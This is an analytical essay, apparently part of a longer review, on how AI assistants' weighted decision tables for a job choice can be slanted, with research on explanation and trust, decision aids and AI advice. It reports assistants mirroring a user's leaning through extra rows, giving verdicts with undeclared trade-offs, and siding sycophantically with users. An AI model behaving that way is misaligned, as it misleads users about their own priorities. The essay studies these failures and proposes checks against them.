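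The facts about the jobs are the same in every version. The last two tables have false rigour, meaning that they look like careful analysis but unexamined inputs determined the result. Here that input is the number of rows. An assistant can produce such a table without intending to. When Conlon and Schwardmann reversed only the user's leaning, the considerations their chatbot raised shifted towards the new leaning, and in a table such considerations become rows.

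The effect is easy to work out because evenings and security have the same scores for each job (100, 0 and 75). The totals therefore depend only on w, the share of the weight that pay gets:

stay = 100(1 − w)

startup = 100w

larger firm = 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w

Setting these totals equal gives the limits mentioned earlier. The larger firm ties with staying at w = 1/3 and with the startup at w = 0.6, and it wins between those values. If all rows have equal weight, two rows for pay give pay 50% of the total weight, three give it exactly 60%, which ties the larger firm with the startup, and four put the startup ahead.

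Dividing an objective is fine in itself. If the four pay rows had shared pay's original 40%, the totals would still be 60, 40 and 65. The equal weights distorted the totals because they made a free evening each week worth 1,875 a year, when her own answers implied about 6,560.

### Weights, scores and missing options

An assistant can also bias a table through the weights, the scores or the choice of options. Even if it keeps the user's ranking of her objectives, it can change the weights a lot. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that the numbers people choose depend on the starting point they are given. Someone told to start by giving 10 points to the least important of four objectives might give the others 20, 40 and 70. If told to start with 100 for the most important, the same person might give the others 90, 80 and 70. The top objective gets 50% of the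 weight the first way and 29% the second. Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the objectives. For the user's three objectives, 10, 20 and 40 points would give pay 57% of the weight, just short of what the startup needs, while 80, 90 and 100 would give it 37%.

*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that a ranking can depend on the scoring scale even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the assistant keeps the user's weights but scores evenings out of the seven in a week and enters the chance of keeping each job as a plain percentage. Staying gets 57 for evenings and 95 for security, and the startup gets 0 and 55. The totals become about 44 for staying, 54 for the startup and 56 for the larger firm. The larger firm's lead over the startup shrinks from 25 points to 2.5, and her present job drops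 from second place to last. Each score is defensible on its own, but she chose each weight for the full distance from worst to best, and the scores for evenings and security no longer cover that distance.

Leaving out an option can be just as effective. Without the larger firm, the startup only has to outscore her present job, which it does once pay has more than 50% of the weight. Three rows for pay would then be enough to put the startup first.

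### People overweight what a table spells out

Human analyses have the same weakness. The splitting bias is the tendency to give an objective more total weight after it is divided into parts, as happened with job security in the study mentioned earlier. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight attributes in value trees, diagrams in which broad objectives branch into more specific ones. The trees had three objectives, spelled out in three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

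Weber and colleagues think that detail makes an objective easier to notice and recall. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. If so, a user who is given the six-row table and invited to change the weights will probably not move them far enough.

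Warning people about this bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case of lake and river regulation. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but for nearly all the local residents, an objective's total weight grew in proportion to the number of parts it had, as pay's does in the equal-weight table. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, add that some of the students had treated the task as a calculation exercise. Someone asking an assistant about a job offer is probably more like the residents.

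Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), however, argue in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that group averages can't show whether a particular person has the bias. In an example from Pöyhönen's thesis, an objective's average weight rose from about half to 64% when people weighted its four parts instead, but one person's weight for it rose only from 77% to 79%. In a later experiment, dividing an objective raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. Extra rows for pay would therefore push most users towards the startup, but nobody can predict their effect on this user. Pöyhönen suggests that analysts check by asking what happens to the weights if they divide an attribute.

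Lopsided structures are normal in professional analyses. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy analyses, and in only five did every main branch have the same number of detailed objectives. In the median case, the largest branch had 2.5 times as many as the smallest. Most analysts had clients weight the broad objectives first and then divide each weight among its parts, which limits the simple form of the bias. Some also hid the parts until clients had weighted the broad objectives. An assistant could do the same by asking how much pay matters before it mentions bonuses or equity.

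The assistant chose how many rows to write, and if the winner depends on that choice, it should at least tell the user. The detailed table might be the better one, since a separate row for equity may remind her of something she had overlooked. Marttunen and colleagues accept that when two methods give different weights, nobody can tell which set reflects a person's true opinion.

### When the criteria don't settle the verdict

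The six-row table prints its weights, but an assistant can also list what favours each job and then name a winner without saying how it traded one thing against another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this silent value completion. It means giving a definite verdict that the stated criteria don't settle, without declaring the trade-off needed to reach it. The term describes what a model writes and implies nothing about its intentions.

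One example compares two answers to the question of how to get to campus. The first names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The second is very short and recommends only one way. Of the four criteria, each answer passes the two that the other fails. If the two criteria the first answer passes get 35% each and the other two get 15% each, the first answer wins by 70 to 30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, so the criteria alone don't determine which answer wins.

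Pan and colleagues studied models that judge short texts rather than advise people. They gave six open models the exact result on each of five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one text was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule banned weights and majority voting. All six models handled every clear case correctly, but when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Many of these verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two texts' labels. All 577 verdicts that favoured the same text both times favoured the one that was ahead on more criteria.

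If that habit carries over to advice, splitting rows would work even in a table without weights. The startup leads on four of the six rows, so a model that counts wins will favour it.

Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the violations, with three open models breaking the rule only twice in 9,720 conflicts. The difficulty returns when nobody supplies a rule. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicting pairs of texts, each in both orders, and left the trade-offs open. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had relied on. Under the explicit rule, it named a winner in none of the 400 cases, but the two prompts also asked for different kinds of output, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. The omission was less common in a smaller test with open-ended texts, where the model stated its trade-off in 29 of the 36 cases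 in which it named a winner.

An assistant's scores can also hide a conflict between criteria. In 23 of the open-ended comparisons, four human raters had agreed exactly on which text was better on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, which had the explicit rule, should have withheld a verdict, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 usable replies. Each time it had followed the rule, because its own scores rated the winner at least as good on every criterion. Similarly, if an assistant scored the startup high enough on evenings and security, a table of jobs would show no trade-off. Halo effects could produce such scores.

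The source of the scores matters even when people supply them. Pan and colleagues took human raters' scores on three criteria and used a computer to apply the same rule. The result contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when the rule used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other raters. A table can therefore follow a sound rule and still give the wrong answer for its reader if someone else supplied the scores.

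Some systems have the model do the whole analysis. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that extracts criteria from a company's documents, has five simulated experts rank them, and turns the average ranking into weights. The model then scores each option. The person making the decision supplies the documents, the question and the options, but nobody asks what trade-offs they would accept. The weights are explicit, so this is not silent value completion, but they don't reflect any person's priorities. The researchers used language models to compare the resulting reports with those of simpler systems, and one of the standards for judging them rewarded quantitative support. A report could do well on that standard even if its weights didn't suit the reader.

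### Does showing the reasoning make people accept the advice?

An unsound analysis does more harm if it is also more persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. They predicted whether a candidate would be hired, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. In the second half, they also had a rating of the candidate's personality, the most important of the three factors, and knew that the AI did not have it.

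They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of these later decisions when they saw only its recommendation, and in about 81.5% when they also saw its reasoning. Having the personality rating, which the AI lacked, improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with a short version of it and 15.0 with a long one. The effect of seeing the reasoning was modest, and people in every group still gained a lot from what they alone knew. The user is in a similar position, since she knows things about herself and her present job that the assistant doesn't.

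Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a consequence table in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some people saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7% against 69.8%) but less likely to overrule wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%).

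The components influenced people only when the components agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the components agreed, so agreement did not make the verdict more likely to be right. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, but they did not treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. Similarly, a user may see four separate reasons to choose the startup when it comes out ahead on four rows that all measure pay.

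Following the advice more often did not hurt these participants overall. People who saw the components and written explanations judged 66.9% of prices correctly, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict, because the AI was right more often than they were. The user can't count on that advantage, because an assistant may know more than she does about startups but not about how much she values her evenings.

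Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. People with a high-school background in science judged whether an AI's answers to difficult exam problems were correct, and half of the answers were. Each group had only 25 people. The percentages below follow from the reported accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
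|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support a weaker claim, since each raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only two to five. By their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, people who saw no explanation did worst. Showing arguments on both sides was the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. This is the study's most useful result, but it needs repeating because the groups were small.

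People may also judge advice by whether its reasons sound like their own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. When choosing which adviser to ask, people most often (40% of choices) picked the one that argued from their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. This is some evidence that people don't only want agreement, but it also suggests that a table whose rows repeat the user's own words could persuade her whatever it recommends.

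None of these experiments gave one group a weighted table and another group the same content as a paragraph, so they can't show how much the table itself persuades people. *ReTrace* (2025) comes closer with a small study of displays that organise a model's reasoning visually. Participants rated the reasoning as slightly sounder when it was organised this way, but they were no better at judging the answers. The questions were so easy that people were right about 94% of the time even with the raw text, which left little room for improvement.

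### Can the user contest the table line by line?

A table is still easier to challenge than a paragraph of reasons, because the user can see, for instance, that pay appears four times. But that helps only if people check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about research papers that listed each claim in a model's answer with the evidence for it. Its 26 participants reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Some were short of time and edited little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who are already sceptical may be more likely to look at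 the evidence.

Checking the table line by line also can't reveal options or objectives that the assistant left out. The user can't question the larger firm's score if that firm isn't in the table, or the weight of an objective that was never listed. She needs her own list of objectives and options to compare with the table, and some checks that don't depend on spotting a bad entry.

### Checks that separate analysis from decoration

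An assistant can report the weight at which the ranking changes, which is 60% for pay in the original table. The startup comes first only if the user values the extra 30,000 more than one and a half times as much as her four free evenings and the additional job security combined. She can judge whether she does without knowing decision analysis.

The assistant has to calculate this for each objective as a whole. In the six-row table, changing only the salary weight would not put another job first. Even if that weight were zero and the other five rows stayed equally weighted, the startup and the larger firm would tie at 60. An assistant that tested only the pay rows, one at a time, could report that the startup's lead is robust, even though the lead comes from having four pay rows.

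If the user has given only a rough range for a weight, the assistant can check whether the same option wins throughout that range, as Pan and colleagues recommend. If she says that pay should count for between 50% and 70%, either the larger firm or the startup could win, depending on the exact weight, and the assistant should tell her so.

She can also look for dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of her three jobs dominates another. But suppose the assistant had replaced the larger firm with a second startup that pays 100,000, offers no free evenings and has a 50% chance of lasting two years. The first startup would dominate the second, so no set of weights could rank the second first, and the table would have only two real candidates. If the startup dominates every other option even though she knows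 the job would leave her no free evenings, then a row is missing or the scores are slanted.

The most direct check for mirroring is to run the paired test on the table itself, changing only the stated leaning and keeping the assistant's memory off. The user can compare which options and rows appear, how much total weight each objective gets, and what the cells contain. If the winner changes, she can move the rows, weights or cells from one version into the other, one at a time, to see which caused the change.

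The two versions should differ no more than repeated runs of the same version do. Comparing only the cells would miss the problem in the opening example, because every score for pay, evenings and security is the same in both slanted tables. Adding up the weights of each objective's rows would reveal it, since pay has 67% of the weight in one table and 17% in the other.

The experiments closest to this test did not compare the rows, weights and cells of tables that a model had written for users with opposite leanings, so we can't infer from their results how often such tables would fail. Conlon and Schwardmann reversed people's leanings but counted the considerations a chatbot raised, and Pradhan and colleagues scored whole replies. Pan and colleagues examined verdicts criterion by criterion, but they swapped the order of two texts, not a user's leaning. Since reversing people's leanings did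 change which considerations the chatbot raised, mirroring is most likely to enter through the rows, and the most useful single check is to count how many rows measure the same thing.

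## Do people decide better with structured help?

A user can check a table for slant, but that doesn't show that people who work through one end up in more suitable jobs than people who talk the choice over. To test this, researchers must first define a better decision when no option is right for everyone.

### What counts as better

Much of the research comes from medicine, where two treatments may have similar survival rates but different side effects. Researchers there often measure values congruence, or whether a person's choice fits what she says matters to her. By the user's weights, joining the larger firm would be congruent and joining the startup would not.

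This measure takes her stated values as given. If her excitement had raised the weight on pay to 65% before anyone recorded it, joining the startup would count as congruent, so an assistant that fed her excitement could score well. The measure also ignores options nobody listed. If only two jobs were listed, staying would count as congruent even if she would have preferred the larger firm.

Researchers can also ask people months later whether they regret their choice, but regret depends partly on luck. Someone might choose a job at a startup carefully and lose it when the company folds, or choose it on a whim and do well. People also tend to grow fonder of whatever they picked, which can hide a poor choice.

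Tests of knowledge are easier to score because the questions have right answers, but someone can know all the odds and still choose against her own priorities. Questionnaires on decisional conflict measure how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about her values a person feels. An assistant could lower her score just by telling her she has made a great choice. Later well-being is closer to what she wants from the decision, but health and family affect it too, and a new job may take years to have its full effect.

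Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure whether people decide better. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* reviewed 86 trials and found that 76 measured at least one aspect of how people decided or how good the choice was. Those 76 trials used 17 different instruments.

### Trials with patients

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options for a medical decision, gives the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which of these matter to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials dealt with 71 decisions, most often about heart treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment. They compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information, material on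 an unrelated topic or nothing.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge of the options, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about personal values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
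| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | No detectable difference | 22 |

If 40 in 100 patients under usual care made a choice that matched their informed values, a ratio of 1.75 would mean that 70 in 100 did so with an aid. The reviewers have moderate confidence in the 1.75 ratio and high confidence in the other figures. Some of the gain could come from knowledge alone, since patients who misunderstand a treatment can easily pick one that doesn't suit them.

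The trials are good evidence that organised facts and a prompt to think about one's values help people choose. They don't show which of the two helps more.

### What a values exercise adds

Many aids include an exercise to help people clarify their values, such as ranking the features of the treatments, dividing points among those features, or choosing between invented treatments. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises. It excluded trials that tested an exercise only as part of a whole aid, so its results come closer to the effect of the exercise itself.

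That effect is real but small. In the 11 trials that reported it, people who did an exercise chose against their stated values 4 percentage points less often than people who did not (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The Cochrane figure is much larger, probably in part because it compares a complete aid with usual care.

The exercises that best helped people make choices that matched their values were those the reviewers class as decision analysis, in which people say how much each feature matters and a model calculates how well each treatment fits. In online experiments covered by the review, people imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Listing pros and cons or rating the importance of each feature made them feel less conflicted but didn't make their choices fit their values better. Calculating how well each operation fit reduced conflict and also improved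 the match between choices and values. People can therefore feel surer of a choice without having made a more suitable one, which is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how confident its users feel.

The evidence is less clear on whether an exercise should show people how well each option fits their values. Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference in congruence between trials whose exercises did this and trials whose exercises didn't. But in studies that compared exercises directly, the ones that showed the fit did somewhat better, and participants preferred them. The direct comparisons are more persuasive, because there were only 11 separate trials, and they also differed in their patients and decisions. So an assistant should probably show the user which job comes out ahead on her weights.

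Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that if an exercise tells someone which option matches her answers, and researchers then check whether she chose that option, the researchers may partly be measuring whether she followed the exercise's suggestion. To rule that out, researchers would have to record her values in some other way.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) shows that different measures of a good decision can give different results. Its 282 participants, who had all had some other cancer, imagined having early lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiotherapy. One group did no exercise, another ranked six features of the treatments, and a third compared 12 pairs of treatments, each chosen based on their earlier answers. The third group did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted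 than the others, but their choices fitted their values better than those of the group with no exercise.

The researchers devised this last measure after collecting the data. They inferred the third group's values from the paired comparisons and everyone else's from rankings, so the difference might come from how they measured values rather than from the choices. The group with no exercise also ranked the features only after choosing. In the job experiment described earlier, students came to care less about whatever their chosen job lacked. A similar shift here would have made the no-exercise group look more consistent than it was.

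Open discussion, the kind of help most like an ordinary chat, gave weak results overall. There were exceptions. In a trial of 894 women with heavy periods, those who talked through their preferences chose invasive treatment less often and were more satisfied, while information alone did not change what women chose. In a trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication but also increased distress. People led these conversations, and a chatbot might do better or worse.

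All of this evidence is also limited as a guide to choosing a job. The developers of a decision aid usually fix the options and their features in advance, with experts' help, so patients don't have to work these out themselves. Someone choosing a job may have to discover that she wants a short commute only because it frees her evenings, or that a third employer exists. The trials mostly test what happens after somebody else has done that work, so they don't measure how much people gain from a longer list of objectives or a better set of alternatives.

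### When giving reasons leads to a worse choice

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that analysing a choice can make people less satisfied with it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, they showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their degree and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and, after the experimenter had left the room, picked one to take home.

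Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, a researcher who didn't know which group each student had been in phoned 40 of them to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. On a combined score, those who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, although both groups had initially given their chosen posters similarly high ratings.

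Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to say what was good about a funny poster than about a Monet. The students who gave reasons listed about twice as many good points as bad ones for the funny posters, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. At home they stopped thinking about those reasons, and their usual taste returned.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared students' preferences with expert opinion in two studies. In the first, students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated them. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some gave reasons for their preferences, and others rated how much each piece of information about every course influenced them. Both groups' choices moved away from expert opinion, and rating everything did more harm than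 giving reasons. This raises a concern about recommending consequence tables, since filling one in also means going through every feature of every option.

But agreeing with experts is a poor test of a personal choice. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone who likes a jam the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, which is why they went on to measure satisfaction with the posters. *Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality* also compares people's ratings with experts'. Its participants rated eight Olympic dives twice, half an hour apart, once with reasons and once without. Their ratings were further from the judges' scores when they gave reasons, even if they had already rated the same dives without them. There are accepted standards for judging a dive, so the result is informative about judgement, but it is weak evidence about whether people will be happy with a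 choice.

The poster experiment was small, and its details are less certain than its main result. Most of the loss of satisfaction was among students who had taken few art courses, but the difference between them and the other students could have been due to chance. Wilson and colleagues don't expect the effect everywhere. People can probably explain why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most are the real ones. In other experiments, people who concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their minds in this way.

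The explanation also assumes that people often don't know what drives their preferences. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that different parts of psychology have reached very different conclusions about whether they do. The correlation of about 0.80 mentioned earlier between the weights people report and the weights they use suggests that people can explain some choices quite well.

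Some reasons for taking a job are easier to state than others. The user can say exactly what 30,000 a year is worth to her, but she may struggle to explain why she wants to build something from nothing. If she leaves that out, the table will favour whatever is easy to state. If the result disappoints her, a good analyst might find the missing objective by asking why. Listing reasons, as in the poster experiment, doesn't include this step, so the experiment shows why the step is needed, but not that full decision analysis would backfire.

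The medical trials offer some evidence that structured thinking doesn't regularly lead people to choices they later regret. In the Cochrane review, patients who used decision aids scored 1.2 points lower on regret than patients who had usual care. The confidence interval (3.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher) leaves room for only a trivial increase in regret, but the result doesn't show much benefit either. Timing may partly explain this, since Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which an exercise didn't reduce regret until a year after people had acted on their choice.

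*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes a trade-off in which intuitive answers can be biased, but people are more likely to make errors in an analysis the more complicated it seems to them. On this view, an assistant could help by doing the arithmetic and keeping the table short, since a table with 15 rows might leave someone worse off than relying on their first impression.

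### Can people learn to do it themselves?

Training people is an alternative to having an assistant run the procedure, but the evidence for it is more indirect. In online experiments, a short lesson on common biases made people reflect more before answering, and so did asking them to justify their decisions. Making them wait before answering did not help. Justification seems to be useful when a tempting answer is wrong and people can catch the error by checking, which does not apply to choosing a poster.

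Some people can also learn one part of decision analysis. In the lake study, most of the students but few of the residents avoided the splitting bias after training. Neither kind of result shows that trained people later choose jobs or treatments that suit them better. An instructor or experimenter prompted the participants, who may not use the method at home when they already have a favourite option.

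### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of assistants. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the assistant had personal information about the user, whether it aimed for concrete advice, and how much its instructions stressed safety. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

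By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice about their hobbies, which makes the first figure less remarkable, but the 16-point gap is still considerable. More than 60% of people reported following advice even when a language model had graded it as high-stakes. People reported following career advice less often than health advice (65% against 73%), and those with a personalised assistant reported following its advice slightly more often than the others (77.7% against 73.6%).

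The advice did not improve well-being more than talking about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. People who followed advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

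It is easy to read too much into this result when judging decisions. Three weeks may be long enough for advice about sleep to have an effect, but a user who took the larger firm's offer might not have started work by then. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. People reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether what they did fitted their values. The best reading is that people act on an assistant's advice often enough for its quality to matter, and that a single helpful-sounding conversation doesn't reliably improve their lives.

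People pay some attention to the reasons an assistant gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But an assistant that mirrors preferences can justify its advice well, so paying attention to reasons offers people limited protection against mirroring.

Access to good facts may not be enough, either. The Oxford Internet Institute reports a study in which people who used language models to help with medical decisions did no better than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information the models needed, and the replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones. An analyst would ask for the information needed, which is some reason to think a more structured conversation would help, though the study doesn't show that it would.

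### An assistant that asks before it steers

In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) studied a more structured conversation with 62 people who were in the middle of a big life decision. Each person first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an assistant that sorted the thoughts into feelings and values, practical circumstances, and past experience. For each category, the assistant added the number of thoughts to the number of times the person had expanded on one.

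The assistant originally steered the conversation towards the category with the lowest total. For this study, it instead paused, described the imbalance and asked whether the person recognised it, why it might be there and what they would like to explore next. The 62 people went through this process 232 times in total.

People recognised the pattern in 89% of cases but chose the direction the assistant would have taken in only 45%. Their explanations varied a lot even when the totals looked alike. In one set of 19 similar cases, people gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation in the researchers' scheme. The most common kind overall, at 28%, was that they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. Others blamed guilt, habit or the nature of the decision, and some didn't know why.

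When an assistant checks a user's message against a list of objectives and finds that she wrote only about pay, she may have forgotten her evenings, or she may have decided she can do without them for two years. The assistant can find out which by asking one question. If it treats every gap as an oversight, it will sometimes push her towards things she has already ruled out.

When people kept talking, they moved away from the category they had dwelt on most in 74% of cases. Tarvirdians and colleagues take this as a sign that showing people a pattern can broaden their thinking without overruling them. The evidence is weak because someone choosing at random among three categories would leave the dominant one about 67% of the time, and the study had no group that talked to the assistant without seeing the pattern.

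The researchers did not measure whether anyone decided better, and don't claim to have. They call for a controlled comparison between structured help and an assistant that steers people without telling them. They say a single session can't show whether a big decision was good, because the outcomes take months or years to appear, so researchers would have to judge the process instead.

### Helping a group use what it knows

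The clearest gain in decision quality comes from a task with a right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026) asked 414 people, in 138 groups of three, to choose the best of three candidates for an academic post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The best candidate had the most attributes rated "exceptional", but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew.

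A third of the groups had no help. In the others, a language model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It sent these messages either to the whole group or privately to individuals. The model was not given the ratings or the name of the best candidate.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
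|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts about that candidate that members shared, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

This is a large improvement from an assistant that only managed the discussion. But groups counted as successful only if their choice was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to agree. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member rather than finding the right candidate. Private messages worked equally well, but the increase in shared facts was statistically clear only when the model wrote to the whole group, so pooling information can't easily explain their success.

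The experiment also settled in advance how to weight the attributes, which is the question a decision analyst spends most time on. Its instructions told participants to count exceptional ratings, which amounts to giving every attribute the same weight. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer. It might well help a couple deciding whether to move for one partner's job, since each knows things the other doesn't. A user deciding alone has nobody to pool information with, but might still find a summary and a well-timed objection useful.

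### The full procedure against ordinary chat

None of these studies compared an assistant that follows the analyst's whole procedure with ordinary chat. The medical trials tested prepared aids against usual care, Luettgau and colleagues tested advice against talk about hobbies, and Tarvirdians and colleagues had no comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots, but neither chatbot acted as an analyst. They found that the number of questions a chatbot asked did not explain its effect, but the chats lasted only about three minutes.

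A direct trial would recruit people facing a real choice, such as whether to accept a job offer, and randomly assign them to one of two assistants. One would be an ordinary assistant, and the other would follow the analyst's procedure from objectives to sensitivity analysis. Both groups should have about the same time and access to the same facts. Otherwise, a better result might come from extra thinking or information.

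The researchers should record everyone's values some days before the conversation, because a chat can temporarily shift people's priorities, and should record them with a different method from the one in the table. That would reduce the circularity that Witteman and colleagues describe. They should also note the options each person considered, and ask about regret and well-being a year later. If people given the full procedure more often chose an option they had not thought of at the start, and were still glad of it a year later, that would be evidence of a benefit the medical trials could not have detected.

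Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people who use ordinary chat choose against their stated values, and the full procedure cuts this to 16%, the same four-point improvement that values exercises achieved. Researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 2,900 people in total, somewhat more than the 2,302 Luettgau and colleagues recruited for their whole study.

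## What moves an assistant from mirroring to analysis?

A trial like that needs an assistant that follows the analyst's procedure even when the user clearly hopes for a particular answer. Recent tests suggest that telling the assistant to do this, the easiest approach, works badly.

### Telling the assistant to be neutral

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about how soon to wash up. Each prompt included both accounts in full and asked the model whose side it took. Only the order and labels changed between versions of a dispute, so each account was labeled "my side" in some prompts and "their side" in others. A model that judged the accounts on their content would back the same person in every version.

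GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were both more likely to side with an account when it was presented as the user's own. On average, this raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of siding with the account by 9.3 for GPT-4.1, enough to turn an even chance into near certainty, and by 16.1 for Qwen.

The researchers then tried three instructions. Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 under all of them. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 when told to ignore which party was the user, or to estimate what it would say if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other party by 5.9. An assistant with that instruction might argue for staying because the user wants to leave. Her preference would still determine the advice, and the paired test would detect this just as it detects flattery.

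Models seem bad at pretending not to know something. In a companion test, GPT-4.1 made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without their race and gender. The two sets of answers differed by 3.9 on the same log-odds scale. Telling the model to imagine that it didn't know these details widened the gap to 9.2. The gap was still 7.3 when the conversation included a version of the question without these details and the user told the model to think only about that version. So if a user has mentioned her resignation letter, asking the assistant to forget it is probably useless, and she would do better to start a new conversation.

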